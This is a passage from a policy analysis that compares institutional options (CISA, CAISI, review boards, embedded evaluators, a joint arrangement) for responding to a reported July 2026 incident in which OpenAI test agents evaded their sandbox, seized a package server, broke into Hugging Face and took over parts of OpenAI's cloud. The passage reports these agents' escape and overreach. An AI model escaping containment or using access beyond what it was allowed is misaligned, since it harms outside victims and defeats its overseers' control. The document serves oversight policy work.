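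The bill excludes tests that affect outsiders, perhaps because its sponsors had other dangers in mind. Its text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI told the public what had happened. The exclusion would be easy to remove, and while it remains, the bill does not cover the best-known examples of the problem.

Even with that change, a power to order shutdowns would have done little in July. Nobody in government could have ordered OpenAI to stop without knowing that the agents were OpenAI's, and the bill gives companies 15 days to report. The powers to preserve records and subpoena documents would have been more useful, since they could have secured the transcripts.

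A mistaken order could also do harm, because hospitals and banks may depend on a model that the government suddenly switches off. The sponsors anticipated this objection, so an order has to be proportionate, CISA must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules, and the options include moving users to an earlier version of the model. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, though it would have to obey in the meantime.

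The effect on trust is harder to address, because a developer might hesitate to describe a suspicious alert to an agency that could shut down its main product. The bill treats voluntary disclosure as a reason to reduce a fine, which helps only a little. CISA could separate the staff who help companies from those who issue orders.

If Congress passed both of Moran's bills as written, a developer might have to report the same incident to Commerce within seven days and to Homeland Security within 15. A single form shared by both departments would be better. *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that the sponsors introduced the shutdown bill on 23 July, the same day as POLITICO's article.

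### A review board that investigates afterwards

Some proposals focus more on who investigates an incident afterward than on who responds first. The main American precedent is the Cyber Safety Review Board, which brought together officials and company experts to investigate major cyber incidents and publish what they learned.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board's best-known case shows why such a board is useful. In 2023, hackers backed by the Chinese state got into US government email accounts through Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's published explanation misidentified the cause. The board reported in April 2024 that the company's "security culture was inadequate" and that avoidable errors had let the hackers in. A similar board could ask why OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July.

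The board also had serious weaknesses. Egan and colleagues count only three completed investigations, and blame part-time members, scarce resources and the lack of subpoena power. Some companies became reluctant to share information during the board's inquiry into Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against telephone companies.

That inquiry never finished. In January 2025 the Trump administration removed all members of Homeland Security's advisory committees, including the board's, to end what it called "the misuse of resources", according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. Senators asked for the board's return that May (Office of Sen. Warner, 2025). DHS (2023) had proposed writing the board into law, which would have made it harder to dismiss, but Congress had not done so.

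Egan and colleagues propose an AI Security Review Board with full-time members, subpoena power, published criteria for choosing cases, and liability protection for companies that cooperate. The board would also need strict rules on conflicts of interest. CrowdStrike was among the companies with members on the old board, and it helped OpenAI investigate the July attack.

A July bill from Senator Mark Warner (U.S. Senate, 2026) would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST. CAISI is also in NIST, so the board would be badly placed to investigate one of CAISI's own tests. In September, Senator Ed Markey proposed a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at companies such as OpenAI (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). The most recent bill, reported on 18 November, is bipartisan and would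 create a board for both cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

A combined board makes more sense than Markey's narrower one. Egan and colleagues point out that it may be unclear whether an incident involved AI, and a board should not have to settle that question before starting work.

Review boards are usually criticized for being slow. The Microsoft report came 11 months after the breach, and in that time a developer may have replaced the model under investigation several times. The board could publish early findings, as American air accident investigators usually do within about 30 days of a crash. Some lessons would also remain useful after a model is retired, such as what led to a poor decision to restart a test.

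### Leaving it to companies and outside evaluators

Private specialists such as CrowdStrike and METR did much of the published work on the July attack. They started without waiting for Congress, and they employ some of the few people outside the developers who know how to read a large set of transcripts.

Some of those people could work inside a developer all year as embedded evaluators, outside specialists with access close to an employee's. METR's investigators had only six days at OpenAI, weeks after the attack. An evaluator who had been there since the spring might have understood the message board in May. On 5 July, that person could have explained it to the leaders who were about to restart the test.

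Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, told the December hearing that the incidents "trace back to human decisions", such as those made by the people who designed the sandbox and issued the credentials. He would rely on existing law to make companies take reasonable care. If courts reliably held companies to that standard, companies would have good reason to hire the best responders and give evaluators access.

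The weakness of this approach is that the company under investigation chooses the investigator and sets the terms, while the victim has no say. Evaluators also depend on companies for access, which is more awkward because the field is tiny. METR studied OpenAI's incident, was discussing a review of Anthropic's, and was due to review the UK institute's.

Congress could give evaluators a right of access instead of letting developers decide whether to grant it. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, asked for this at the same hearing. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives draft from June, provides for licensed independent auditors. An evaluator who found a runaway agent would still need somebody to report it to, unless the law let evaluators alert the government and the victim directly. Having promised the developer confidentiality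 should not prevent an evaluator from making that report.

### A joint arrangement split by phase

The remaining option is to divide the work by phase. The response team would lead at first, helping the victim, warning others and looking for the source. Once it had found the originating organisation, that organisation would stop the agent, and the AI safety institute would check whether the agent had stopped. The institute would then lead the investigation into why the agent acted as it did. A review board would examine the most serious cases later.

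Parts of this already appear in the Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in September. According to Sabin, the bill would have NIST write security standards for agents and CISA make sure that federal civilian agencies apply them. The standards would cover logs that agents cannot alter, which investigators would badly need. Egan and colleagues also divide the work. They want CAISI to be the government's lead on AI risks and CISA to run the exercises with CAISI's advice. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to test models more rigorously for sandbox evasion (Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). An institute could then compare an escaped agent with the results of those tests.

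OpenAI and Hugging Face spoke on 17 July without realising that they were dealing with the same incident. Adding CISA, CAISI and a review board could lead to more misunderstandings like this, and each agency might assume that another had called the victim.

A single coordinator at the response team could keep the case from start to finish. An institute analyst would join in the first hour, so nobody would have to explain the case again when the main task changed. The agencies would need to write down this arrangement beforehand and practise it. They would also need a rule that the institute steps aside when its own test caused the incident.

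### How the options compare

The ratings below assume that each body has enough staff, which is not true of CISA at present.

| Option | Speed | Expertise | Powers | Trust | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response team leads | Hours | Strong on networks, weak on models | Mostly advice | Victims are used to calling it | Good |
| Commerce receives reports | Up to 7 days under Moran's bill | Strong on models, through CAISI | Subpoenas and fines under Moran's bill | Good with developers, unless fines damage it | Fair, because CAISI relies on developers |
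| Homeland Security can order shutdowns | Quick orders, but up to 15 days to hear of an incident | Same as the response team | Strongest | Developers may say less | Good from companies, weaker from politicians |
| Review board | Months | Broad, if members are full-time | Subpoenas, if Congress grants them | Depends on legal protection | Best, if the board has its own law |
| Private responders and embedded evaluators | Hours | Strongest on models | Whatever the developer agrees to | High with developers, lower with victims | Weakest |
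| Joint arrangement | Hours, if the agencies have practised | Strong on both | Those of its members | Each side deals with a body it knows | Good, if the institute steps aside from its own cases |

The joint arrangement looks good in theory partly because it combines the best feature of each body. It would not create a right to transcripts, though, so Congress would have to add one.

### The Hugging Face case under a joint arrangement

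Suppose CISA and CAISI had agreed on such an arrangement before July. The times below are guesses about a well-run response, measured from when Hugging Face detected the intruder. Press reports suggest that was on Saturday 11 July.

| Time after detection | Under the joint arrangement | In July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | Hugging Face calls CISA's emergency line | Hugging Face reported to law enforcement, on a date nobody has published |
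| Hour 1 | CISA opens a case and brings in CAISI's analyst on duty | Published accounts do not mention either agency |
| Hours 1 to 4 | Hugging Face removes the dataset carrying the agents' commands and starts replacing credentials; the analyst suspects an agent taking a test | Hugging Face recognised an agent but could not tell whose it was |
| Hours 2 to 6 | CAISI calls the leading developers, asks whether any test agents have got online, and passes on any server name Hugging Face has found | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a worried customer |
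| Hours 6 to 12 | OpenAI checks its package server, finds the traffic and stops the test | OpenAI began stopping the test on 19 July |
| Hours 12 to 24 | OpenAI copies the transcripts and the agents' stored files; CISA warns Modal and the storage company | The companies linked their investigations on 20 July |
| Days 2 to 7 | CAISI reads transcripts and tells other developers what to look for | Anthropic began checking its records after OpenAI's public announcement |
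| Week 2 onwards | A review board asks why OpenAI restarted its tests | No outsider has had enough access to judge |

In this version, OpenAI would have stopped the agents about a week earlier and avoided the events of 19 July, when agents took control of parts of its cloud systems. Hugging Face would still have suffered a serious break-in, because the agents spread through its systems quickly. If Hugging Face did not detect them until Monday 13 July, the attack was nearly over by then, and the arrangement would mostly have helped with the aftermath.

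The plan is most likely to fail when investigators call developers. If the investigators couldn't name the server, an OpenAI employee might honestly reply that the company's test agents had no internet access. A better question would be whether agents had recently defeated any of the company's controls. OpenAI had found agents in control of its package server six days earlier, so a truthful answer would have given investigators a useful lead.

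The outcome is better if the clock starts on 5 July. OpenAI discovers the seizure of its server and calls CAISI the same day, as the October guidance would now encourage it to do. Someone at CAISI would have to answer the phone on the Sunday of a holiday weekend. CAISI then has until 7 July to ask how the company knows that the agents won't find another way out. It has no power to delay the restart, and OpenAI might go ahead anyway, but this is the only version in which the agents might never have reached Hugging Face.
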